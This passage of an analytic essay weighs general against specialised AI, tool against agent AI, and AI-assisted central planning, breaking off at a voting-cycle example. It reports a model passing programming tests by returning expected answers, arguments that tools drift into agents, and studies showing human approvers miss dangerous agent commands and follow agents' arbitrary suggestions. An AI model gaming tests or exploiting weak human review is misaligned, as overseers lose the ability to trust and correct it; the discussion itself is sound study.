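In 2025, OpenAI published an unusually direct comparison between a the programming system built for a contest and a general-purpose model. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, another school contest, it had trained a version of its o1 model specially for competitive programming, and engineers had written procedures for generating, testing and choosing solutions. This system scored 213 points under contest rules, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, with no procedures written for the contest, and it scored 396, comfortably enough for a gold medal.

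This is strong evidence that hand-built specialisation can become obsolete quickly, but weaker evidence that generality beats specialisation, because o3 was newer and had more training. A version of o3 trained for the contest might have done even better.

Professional programming has requirements that a contest doesn't test. Suppose a model fixes a bug in a calendar program by copying 200 lines that already exist elsewhere in the project. The program works and passes every test. But the maintainer, the person responsible for the project, rejects the change because programmers would have to keep both copies consistent for years.

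FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests this kind of judgement by scoring AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the next month, at 49.1%. Breadth matters because a good change depends on understanding the users' requests and the project's direction as well as the code. General models therefore lead the field, but maintainers would still reject much of what they write.

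### An argument from evolution

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence may not be worth having at all. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The species that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and unfussy about food rather than clever. Klotz also cites a finding that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they breed slowly. Humans are the only species to have invented ways of wiping itself out. Klotz thinks the same general ability to solve problems produces both medicines and weapons, so even an AI with the right goals would carry this danger.

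The comparison of lifespans is the weakest part of the argument. It compares a single species, humans, with a whole group of species, horseshoe crabs. Living species of horseshoe crab are much younger than the group's 450 million years, and humans also belong to an old group, the primates. Klotz admits another problem, survivorship bias, since the comparison leaves out the many simple creatures that died out. How long a lineage lasts is also irrelevant to what people want from a diagnostic system.

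The point about weapons applies much better to AI, but it also applies to narrow systems. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that designs drugs and reversed the setting that steers it away from poisons. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Klotz regards the possibility that intelligence could prevent an extinction as the most compelling objection, but calls it speculative. It is a little less speculative than Klotz suggests, because NASA deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022.

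### Which step is stuck

A more practical doubt is whether greater intelligence would solve the hardest public problems. The draft book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* points out that climate change and poverty are partly problems of mass coordination. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and even a superintelligence may not find one because none may exist.

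The chapter also says there is no good reason to assume that fluency with language will lead to scientific creativity. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have largely provided such a reason. But the argument about coordination doesn't depend on AI being weak.

Suppose a climate plan needs knowledge (which it has a 90% chance of getting), money (80%), agreement (10%) and enforcement (50%). If these chances are independent, the plan has a 3.6% chance of success. A machine that made the knowledge perfect would raise that only to 4%. Increasing the chance of agreement to 50% instead would raise it to 18%.

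What holds up progress depends on the problem. Engineers know how to generate electricity without burning coal, but they don't yet have cheap ways to make clean cement or fly long distances without oil. Specialised systems that search for new materials could help with those. With methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, the difficulty is getting people to act. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites and AI to find large leaks and alerts the governments and companies responsible. In 2024 it reported that they had responded to about 1% of some 1,200 alerts. A year later the rate had risen to 12%, but a better detector would do little about the alerts that still go unanswered.

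Poverty programmes have similar limits. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo used a narrow program that estimated from mobile phone records who was poor enough to receive emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues found that it wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer people than the geographical methods the government had considered. But they estimated that a full register of households would have done better than the phone records. No method of choosing recipients could increase the budget.

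Even in mathematics, discovery is no longer the only slow step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, but expected some to follow if human mathematicians understood the new ideas. That understanding takes people much longer than three hours. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written before the October release, noted that the number of new papers had doubled in some areas of mathematics in under a year, but that the value of AI's contributions was difficult to judge.

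The best reply to this is that knowledge can make agreement unnecessary. In the earlier ten-state example, a cut costs a state 3 and brings it only 1. If an invention lowered the cost to 0.5, every state would make the cut out of self-interest, without a treaty or fines. Something like this has happened with solar panels, whose price fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Countries that would never have accepted a binding limit on coal now build solar farms because they are cheap.

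My imaginary climate plan was therefore too pessimistic in treating the four steps as independent. But inventions can't settle every dispute this way. If two countries claim the same island, no invention can give all of it to both. The inventions that do help could also come from specialists or from a general model that only advises, so they are a reason to want more research and only indirectly a reason to want a superintelligence.

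### Problems that cross fields

Advocates of general systems can reply that specialists miss the connections between problems. Suppose a region has 100 square kilometres of farmland. An energy planner, asked to replace oil, assigns 60 of them to fuel crops, and a food planner, asked to prevent shortages, assigns 60 to wheat. Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they need 120 square kilometres. A system that understood both subjects would detect the conflict.

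A shared map would also reveal this clash, without any intelligence. Problems are harder to catch when nobody knew there was a connection to look for. For example, the fuel crops might need a fertiliser that pollutes a river and ruins a fishery, pushing more people into the city just as its housing plan assumes fewer. To foresee this, someone has to consider fisheries when the question is about oil. Breadth is an advantage here, and the Riemann proof suggests that a general model can bring together more material than one person could.

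Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems of combined specialists "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". This works well when engineers know in advance what information the parts must exchange, as when a design program passes measurements to a costing program, but less well in cases like the fishery, where they don't. A reasonable compromise is to have a general model look for connections and call on specialist systems for the forecasts and calculations. The general model could act purely as an adviser, leaving ministers to decide whether the region should give up some fuel, some wheat or the fishery.

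## Whether AI can be kept to the role of a tool

Ministers can keep choosing between fuel, wheat and the fishery only if the general model remains an adviser. The independent researcher Gwern doubts that this can last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents get more done than tools because no human slows them down, and that they also become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. The "want" in the title is figurative, as most of the pressure to build agents comes from customers, companies and armies that prefer results to recommendations.

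### The slowest part of the process

Gwern's clearest example of people slowing a machine down is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time each trade takes, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the firm's trading speed.

Suppose a trading program and its human supervisor each spend one second on a trade. Removing the supervisor makes the firm twice as fast. If programmers first make the program 100 times faster, a trade takes 1.01 seconds, nearly all of which is the supervisor's time, and removing the supervisor makes the firm 101 times as fast. So the faster the program gets, the more speed a firm gains by removing people, and it may remove them even if the program's decisions are somewhat worse. The firm then also loses the chance to step in. In 2012, faulty trading software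 cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes.

Speed matters much less for the decisions that advocates of a single decider care about, as Drexler argued. But human involvement can make decisions worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Human players now mainly prepare openings.

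Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but people can disagree about what a transport plan should achieve. A minister's decision to overrule an AI's plan resembles a bad chess move if the minister has misunderstood the traffic, but not if the minister simply cares more about the homes the plan would demolish.

### Learning by acting

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, illustrates how acting can make a system more intelligent. Engineers first trained it to predict moves in human games, which brought it to roughly professional level. It then played against itself, tried positions that appeared in none of those games, and became better than any human.

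A program can also learn from far less data if it chooses what to look at. Suppose a disinfectant starts to work at some strength between 0 and 1,000 units. A program that chooses each test can halve the range every time, so ten tests narrow it to about one unit. If someone else picks the strengths at random, the program needs about 2,000 tests to do as well on average. Gwern extends the point to computation, arguing that programs do better when they can decide which part of a picture to examine closely, how long to work on a problem and how to set up their own training.

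Gwern adds that an agent can always act like a tool by only reporting. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

These are good arguments for letting a system act while it learns, but it can often do this where it can't cause harm. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and a Go player can use the finished program purely for advice. The arguments are stronger in fields such as medicine and economics, where simulations are poor and learning requires real experiments. People could run those experiments for the system, but this would be slower.

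Another reply is that most of a language model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action. Nearly all the computing used to train GPT-3.5, the model in the original ChatGPT, went into prediction, and a little further training turned it into a chatbot. Bengio's Scientist AI depends on a similar hope. The reply has become weaker as developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, which does involve acting. Also, if a predictor needs only a little more training to become an agent, anyone who has the predictor can cheaply turn it into one. It may therefore be feasible to build an intelligent tool but hard to prevent people from making it an agent.

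AIs might also become agents without anyone choosing it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AIs on harder tasks makes them behave more like agents. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but weaker evidence of lasting goals, because the cheating was a shortcut within a single task.

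### Plans that include the planner

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, which include the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal, and the more capable the AI is, the better that plan becomes.

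An AI could move beyond the role of a tool without having a hidden motive. A company might ask an AI for the cheapest way to answer 10,000 customer emails a day, and the correct answer might be to have the AI itself answer them.

Armstrong also suggests that a plan could have the same effect less openly, by arranging for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice. Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, already comes close to this. Gwern points out that when many drivers follow its directions, they change the traffic and can make it worse for everyone, even though the program doesn't control any cars.

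A commenter objected that a tool will stop if it is told to do a finite task and stop. Google Maps, for example, gives a route to the place the user asked for. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but carrying out the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. He is right, but somebody still has to adopt the plan. The company can refuse to let the AI send emails, as long as its managers understand what they are agreeing to and don't just choose the cheaper option.

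### Approving only the decisive steps

People can avoid most of the delay Gwern describes by approving only a few important steps. Suppose an agent's job has 1,000 steps that take one second each, and a person needs a minute to approve a step. The job takes about 17 minutes without approvals and about 17 hours if a person approves every step. Approving only three steps adds three minutes.

People may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to take a single step but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Some users probably rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach, not because they had noticed a danger.

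A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, describes an experiment behind Claude Code's switch to automatic mode by default. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks and replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic checker stopped it 89% of the time. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after more than 50 requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less, but the decline is plausible to anyone who has clicked through a long series of warnings.

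Humans may not keep making even the important decisions. As Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes, people usually assume that an expert who works with an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Each analyst studied a dataset with an AI agent, made four choices about how to do the analysis, and then recommended whether to expand or end a policy. Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour.

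The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts didn't necessarily choose badly. But a coin toss had determined most of the analysis, and a reader often couldn't tell that from their explanations.

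The agent also argued for one of the two final recommendations. This had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An official who approves only the last step may therefore be approving a conclusion that earlier steps have largely settled.

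### What an economy of tools might give up

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study published by the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth an economy would lose by restricting AI to tools. It compares two imaginary worlds from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, narrow AI systems help people but never replace a worker or a researcher. In Agent World, AI agents work at least as well as people in any job, and companies can create more agents by buying more computers.

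The model calculates Tool World's output as:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. Agent World has the same equation, except that L becomes L + ωN, where N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many human workers each agent is worth, from 1 to 10.

Adding machines without adding workers helps less and less, so lasting growth in Tool World has to come from more people or better technology. Sytsma expects workforce growth to slow from 0.7% to 0.5% a year. The number of agents has no such limit because it rises with spending on computers, and it can rise faster as computers become cheaper.

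In the model, better technology comes from research, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 people.

Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
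|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of the runs, where agents were inefficient and computers scarce. In the study's results section, Agent World's economy in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but the figure is about three times in the introduction and conclusion and "nearly four times" on the opening page.

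An economy that grows 3.8% a year faster for 20 years ends up only about 2.1 times as large (1.038^20), not 3.6 times. The 3.6 figure is higher because it averages the final sizes, and a few explosive runs raise that average a lot. For example, suppose Agent World's lead grows by 2.4% a year in nine runs and by 16.4% in a tenth, for an average of 3.8%. After 20 years, Agent World is 1.6 times as large in each of the nine runs and 21 times as large in the tenth, so on average it is about 3.5 times as large. Sytsma's median difference of 2.6 points compounds to about 1.7 times, which is a better guide to a typical run.

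An economy 1.7 times as large would still be an enormous gain, but the model partly assumes this result. Sytsma acknowledges that it makes the number of humans the bottleneck in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that people have solved alignment, and it leaves out problems during the transition, such as mass unemployment and political resistance.

The two worlds differ in breadth as well as agency, since Tool World has only narrow systems and Agent World has general ones. The results therefore can't show how much growth would come from a brilliant general adviser like the one Karnofsky had in mind, which might boost research by far more than 90%.

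Sytsma also estimated that Tool World's safety would have to be worth 1.2–2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for its lower output until 2045. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the small chance of explosive growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to 2.4–7.7 times one year's GDP.

Sytsma considers the threshold up to 2045 relatively modest, and a simple calculation supports this. If a society would give up 100 years' worth of GDP to avoid a catastrophe, it should prefer Tool World even if that made the catastrophe just 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points less likely, or up to 7.7 points on the longer view. Many people who worry about AI think the difference in risk is larger than that. But companies would receive much of the extra output, while everyone would share the risk. There is also a strong incentive to hurry,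 because in the model, having agents that can multiply themselves one year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's GDP.

### How far organisations use agents

Companies have adopted agents unevenly so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. In companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, no more than 12% reported scaling up agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing, so even companies that are scaling up agents tend to use them in only a few functions.

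Companies also sometimes take authority back from AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The fall may partly reflect who happened to answer, but it is hard to reconcile with steady pressure to give AI more authority.

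The economic gains are still small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI of all kinds. Although 69% of firms used it, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. That is less than 0.3% a year, much closer to Tool World's gain than to Agent World's.

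There is less evidence about governments. McKinsey also asked whether organisations had used programming agents to build software they would otherwise have bought. In the public and social sector, 17% of respondents said yes, compared with 32% overall. That sector had just 71 respondents, so the difference is at most a hint that public bodies are moving more slowly.

### Rules that hold back a profitable technology

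Gwern accepts that law and fear of disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. Aviation shows that a rule can last a long time despite such pressure. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline flight, but American airlines must still have at least two pilots on board. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless planes could save the industry more than $35 billion a year. In 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator declined to relax its two-pilot rule even for the cruising part of a flight, because it could not show that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two.

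The rule shows that a government can keep a capable machine in a supporting role even when replacing people would save money. It may not be the best rule, since Gwern notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and thinks it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer.

Governments can eventually repeal such a rule for commercial reasons. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, so Concorde had to slow down before it reached the American coast. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, partly to help American companies developing new supersonic planes.

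A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce. Regulators can inspect every airliner, and paying for two pilots doesn't put an airline at a disadvantage, because its rivals must do the same. But a company can run an agent on its own computers without outsiders noticing. Governments also compete with one another, and no regulator stands above them. Gwern points out that the American military long promised to keep a human in the decision to kill, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers discussed autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. A worldwide prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence would reduce the fear of falling behind, but each state would still be tempted to cheat, as in the example of the ten states.

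It is easier to keep AI from having formal authority over collective decisions. A legislature can declare that no order is valid without an official's signature, and courts can refuse to enforce one that lacks it, so the government doesn't need to find every AI agent in the country. But the analysts who followed a coin flip would have signed their recommendations too, so the law would also have to give officials the time and independent advice they need to disagree with the AI.

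## Whether one decision-maker could know enough and combine what people want

An official who overrules an AI may have information the AI lacks, or may want something it hasn't taken into account. A system that decided for everyone would face both problems, because it would have to gather facts scattered among billions of people and combine their conflicting wishes. Better technology could help a great deal with gathering facts, but it can solve only part of the problem of combining wishes.

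### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether one decision-maker could know enough. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan production sensibly. He argued that if the state owns every factory and mine, nobody trades machines and raw materials on a market, so they have no market prices. Planners who want a bridge then can't tell whether to use steel or concrete, because they don't know how valuable the steel would be elsewhere.

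In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself. The board would raise the price of steel when steel ran short and lower it when steel piled up. Lange later put his hopes in computers. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes him as calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". It also describes a national computer network that Victor Glushkov proposed to the Soviet authorities in 1962. They refused to pay for it, so it was never tested.

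Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known answer to Lange in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He objected that nobody ever has all the facts that a planner's calculations start from. Much of what matters is local knowledge that people have about their own circumstances. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. National statistics can't capture this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

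Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a cannery on another continent switches to glass jars. Its manager has never heard of the mine and needs to know only that tin has become more expensive.

Hayek granted that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all this information to reach the same result. He argued that no mind could get the information, so new technology might change the answer. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, says that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that central planning is impossible in principle, and that this is arguably why AI has reopened the debate.

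### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a small model to work out when central control is worthwhile. A company has a headquarters and two managers, who each run a café. All three can make efforts that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds according to their bargaining strength. A manager who owns her café has more of it, because she could still earn something if she fell out with headquarters.

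The model divides the money using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it would add by joining the business, taken over the six possible orders in which the three parties could join one at a time. In two of these orders, a given manager arrives last and completes the company. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the other three, she arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because in this model the managers can't do business together without headquarters.

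Let *G* be the value of a little extra effort by this manager to the whole company, and let *P* be its value when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Two more numbers describe the business:

- The coordination multiplier λ shows how many times more her effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- The autonomy parameter α is the share of *P* that she could earn alone with her café. It lies between 0 and 1.

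Her return on the extra effort is then:

Headquarters owns both cafés: *G*/3 + λ*P*/6

Each manager owns her café: *G*/3 + *P*/6 + α*P*/2

The last term is missing from the first line because a manager who owns no café has nothing to run alone. *G*/3 appears in both lines, so central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives:

λ > 1 + 3α

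Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns both cafés. So if the condition holds, everyone tries harder under central ownership and the company produces more (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1).

Suppose α is 0.2 and *P* is £60. A manager who owns her café gets £10 from the second term and £6 from the third, or £16 on top of *G*/3. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets £10 times λ, so the two arrangements are equal when λ is 1.6. Central ownership is certain to do better if λ is higher than that. It might still do better if λ is lower, because headquarters' extra effort could make up for the managers' smaller effort.

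### When headquarters can learn what the managers know

This calculation assumes that headquarters could run a café without its manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that a café is useless without local knowledge, which only its manager has and which she can't pass on. If headquarters falls out with one manager, owning her café no longer helps it, so the multiplier λ disappears from its dealings with the other manager. In the example, a manager now gets £10 if headquarters owns the cafés, however large λ is, but still gets £16 if she owns hers. Headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is therefore always better, which is Proposition 2, a formal version of Hayek's argument.

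AI could undermine its premise by letting headquarters copy the manager's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that software can read old paper records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts and recordings, and find patterns of fraud that nobody had noticed. Hayek's shopkeeper might once have known best what local customers would buy, but Walmart's headquarters can now often learn more from its sales data. Once local knowledge can be transferred along with the café, Proposition 1 applies again.

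Headquarters might have all the data and still be unable to think about it. For a company with *N* similar cafés whose headquarters can handle only *K* of them, central ownership is certain to do better if:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 for central control to be worthwhile if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Faster processing could therefore justify central control even where coordination brings only modest gains.

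The model shows what has to change for central control to work better, but it measures how hard people try and leaves out how wisely headquarters chooses. It also assumes that knowledge is as useful at headquarters as it was in the café. Only experience can show whether AI can transfer knowledge this well.

### From cookie shops to supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest example comes from the 1980s, when the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

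American retail has also become more concentrated, with the four largest firms' share of sales rising from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Other research finds that companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. These findings fit the model only loosely, because a company can have a huge market share and still let local managers make many decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that past trends don't necessarily predict the effects of more powerful AI.

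Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss reasons why decisions might stay local. People may remain better at reading faces or dealing with rare cases for which there is little data. Distance matters even if machines make every decision, because a rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth before it brakes. Laws may limit mergers or require a licensed doctor to approve a treatment, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, although local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

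### Knowledge that flows outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb says he thinks AI could just as easily move decisions away from the centre. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has a lot of unwritten knowledge of its own, for instance about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already in the franchise manual. If AI can copy unwritten knowledge, a café owner might use it to forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

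Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had already admitted that knowledge could flow this way, but they thought coordination would still favour the centre where it matters most. Goldfarb answers that independent businesses can coordinate too. Online marketplaces such as Amazon's provide payments and logistics to millions of sellers, who still choose what to sell. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. His forecast depends on many people having access to good AI, and he expects this because personal computers and the internet spread quickly. (He warns that dangerous abilities would spread as well.)

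Both sides use the prediction that one person with AI will build a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see it as an example of centralisation, since one person would control so much. Goldfarb says it might be radical decentralisation, since one person could compete with a large corporation. Each such firm would be centralised internally, but a thousand of them would make the economy less centralised.

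Goldfarb says in a footnote that he has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right to be cautious, because although Walmart plans on an enormous scale, it buys lorries and rents land at market prices, and it can tell from its profits whether the plan is working. A world planner who abolished markets would have no market prices or profits to go by. Walmart's shareholders also broadly agree on what they want from it, whereas citizens disagree about what their society is for.

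### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Austrian economists, who follow Mises and Hayek, have a deeper objection to planning by AI. They say some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people trade and choose. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its own surveys had suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what people said they wanted would have predicted the Walkman's success, because the product partly created the demand.

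People remember hunches that succeeded, like the Walkman, and forget the ones that failed. But the failures strengthen the Austrian point in one way, because it took an experiment to tell the good hunches from the bad. An AI planner could also run experiments, such as launching a thousand odd products in small towns and expanding the ones that sold. But it would learn from the sales only if people could spend their own money as they liked, and then it would be running something close to a market.

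Cosmos Institute also doubts that AI can fully capture unwritten knowledge. A bank manager may sense from a borrower's manner that something is wrong without being able to say why. Engineers could record thousands of such meetings, but they would have to choose what to record and might leave out a clue such as the handshake. This difficulty is real but smaller than the institute suggests. Cars now drive themselves, even though people once used driving, as the institute concedes, as an example of a skill that nobody could put into words.

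The knowledge problem is smaller for a single decision-maker that sets prices than for one that orders specific actions. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs one factory £20 and another £80. A planner who wants to order the cheaper cut has to find out both costs, and both owners have a reason to exaggerate. If the planner instead charges £50 for every tonne emitted, the first factory cuts and the second pays, and the planner doesn't need to know which factory has the lower cost. The singleton that Bostrom describes as almost undetectable in everyday life could govern largely in this way. It would still have to set the charge, and the right amount depends on how much harm the emissions do and how much people care about that harm.

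The economist Daron Acemoglu agrees with Hayek about decentralisation but worries more about power. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, he called "AI socialism" an interesting thought experiment that offers only a superficial answer to Hayek. Even if AI could do all of a market's computing, giving the results to a central authority would be dangerous. Stalin's government knew enough about Ukraine's harvests in the early 1930s to seize grain while millions starved, and with better data it could have taken even more.

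Acemoglu also worries that private companies may centralise information, even without a planner, if much of humanity gets its answers from the same few models. He therefore suggests reversing the lesson usually drawn from Hayek and using regulation to keep information and power dispersed.

### How well AI predicts society

A decision-maker also needs to know what will happen. AI forecasters have improved very quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Typical questions in this series are fairly concrete, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

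The summer's gap was too small to show that the people were better. If the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The top four individuals were still all human, though. Adding more machines didn't help, and a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

Other results support this. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest on 20 August. He works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best people. The news agency AFP later reported that AI took the top two places in the final standings. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on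 ForecastBench* made a similar claim about the institute's own test. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this problem, since both teams answered the same questions at the same time.

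AI forecasters have had more trouble beating market prices. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 human and AI forecasters, found that none had demonstrably beaten the price and 442 had done worse. Hayek would have expected this, since a price draws on what many traders know.

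*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a contrary claim from the founder of one forecasting company, who told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to share their results. Even if the story is true, the AI made its money by trading. Its trades move the price towards its forecast, so a successful AI trader makes market prices more accurate and doesn't show that a planner could do without a market.

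Forecasting contests also test only part of what a ruler would need. A minister considering a limit on fishing wants to know how many fish there will be with the limit and without it. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can check both forecasts. Researchers can compare many similar fisheries, but there are no similar cases for a decision about nuclear war. De Neufville argues that people can rarely decide what to do from a single probability, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. He thinks AI will help because it is fast enough to examine far more alternatives than a panel of experts could.

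The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any AI will predict complex systems well. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he builds on Hayek's later work and argues that prediction is especially difficult when the parts of a system influence one another, as people do. Where small errors grow by repeated doubling, even a far more intelligent forecaster can see only a little further ahead. Suppose a small error in describing a society doubles every month. Data a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Errors about real societies don't grow this regularly, and some trends, such as ageing populations, are predictable for decades.

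The difficulty of forecasting is a reason to avoid plans that can't be changed when a forecast turns out to be wrong, so it counts against having a permanent ruler. It isn't a reason to prefer human governments' predictions to a machine's, because governments face the same difficulty and usually forecast worse.

### When majorities go round in circles

Now suppose a machine knew every relevant fact. It would still have to decide whose wishes should prevail when people disagree, and counting votes may not settle this. Three voters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to decide whether their region should give priority to fuel crops, wheat or the fishery:

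| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fuel | Wheat | Fishery |
| Ben | Wheat | Fishery | Fuel |
| Chloe | Fishery | Fuel | Wheat |

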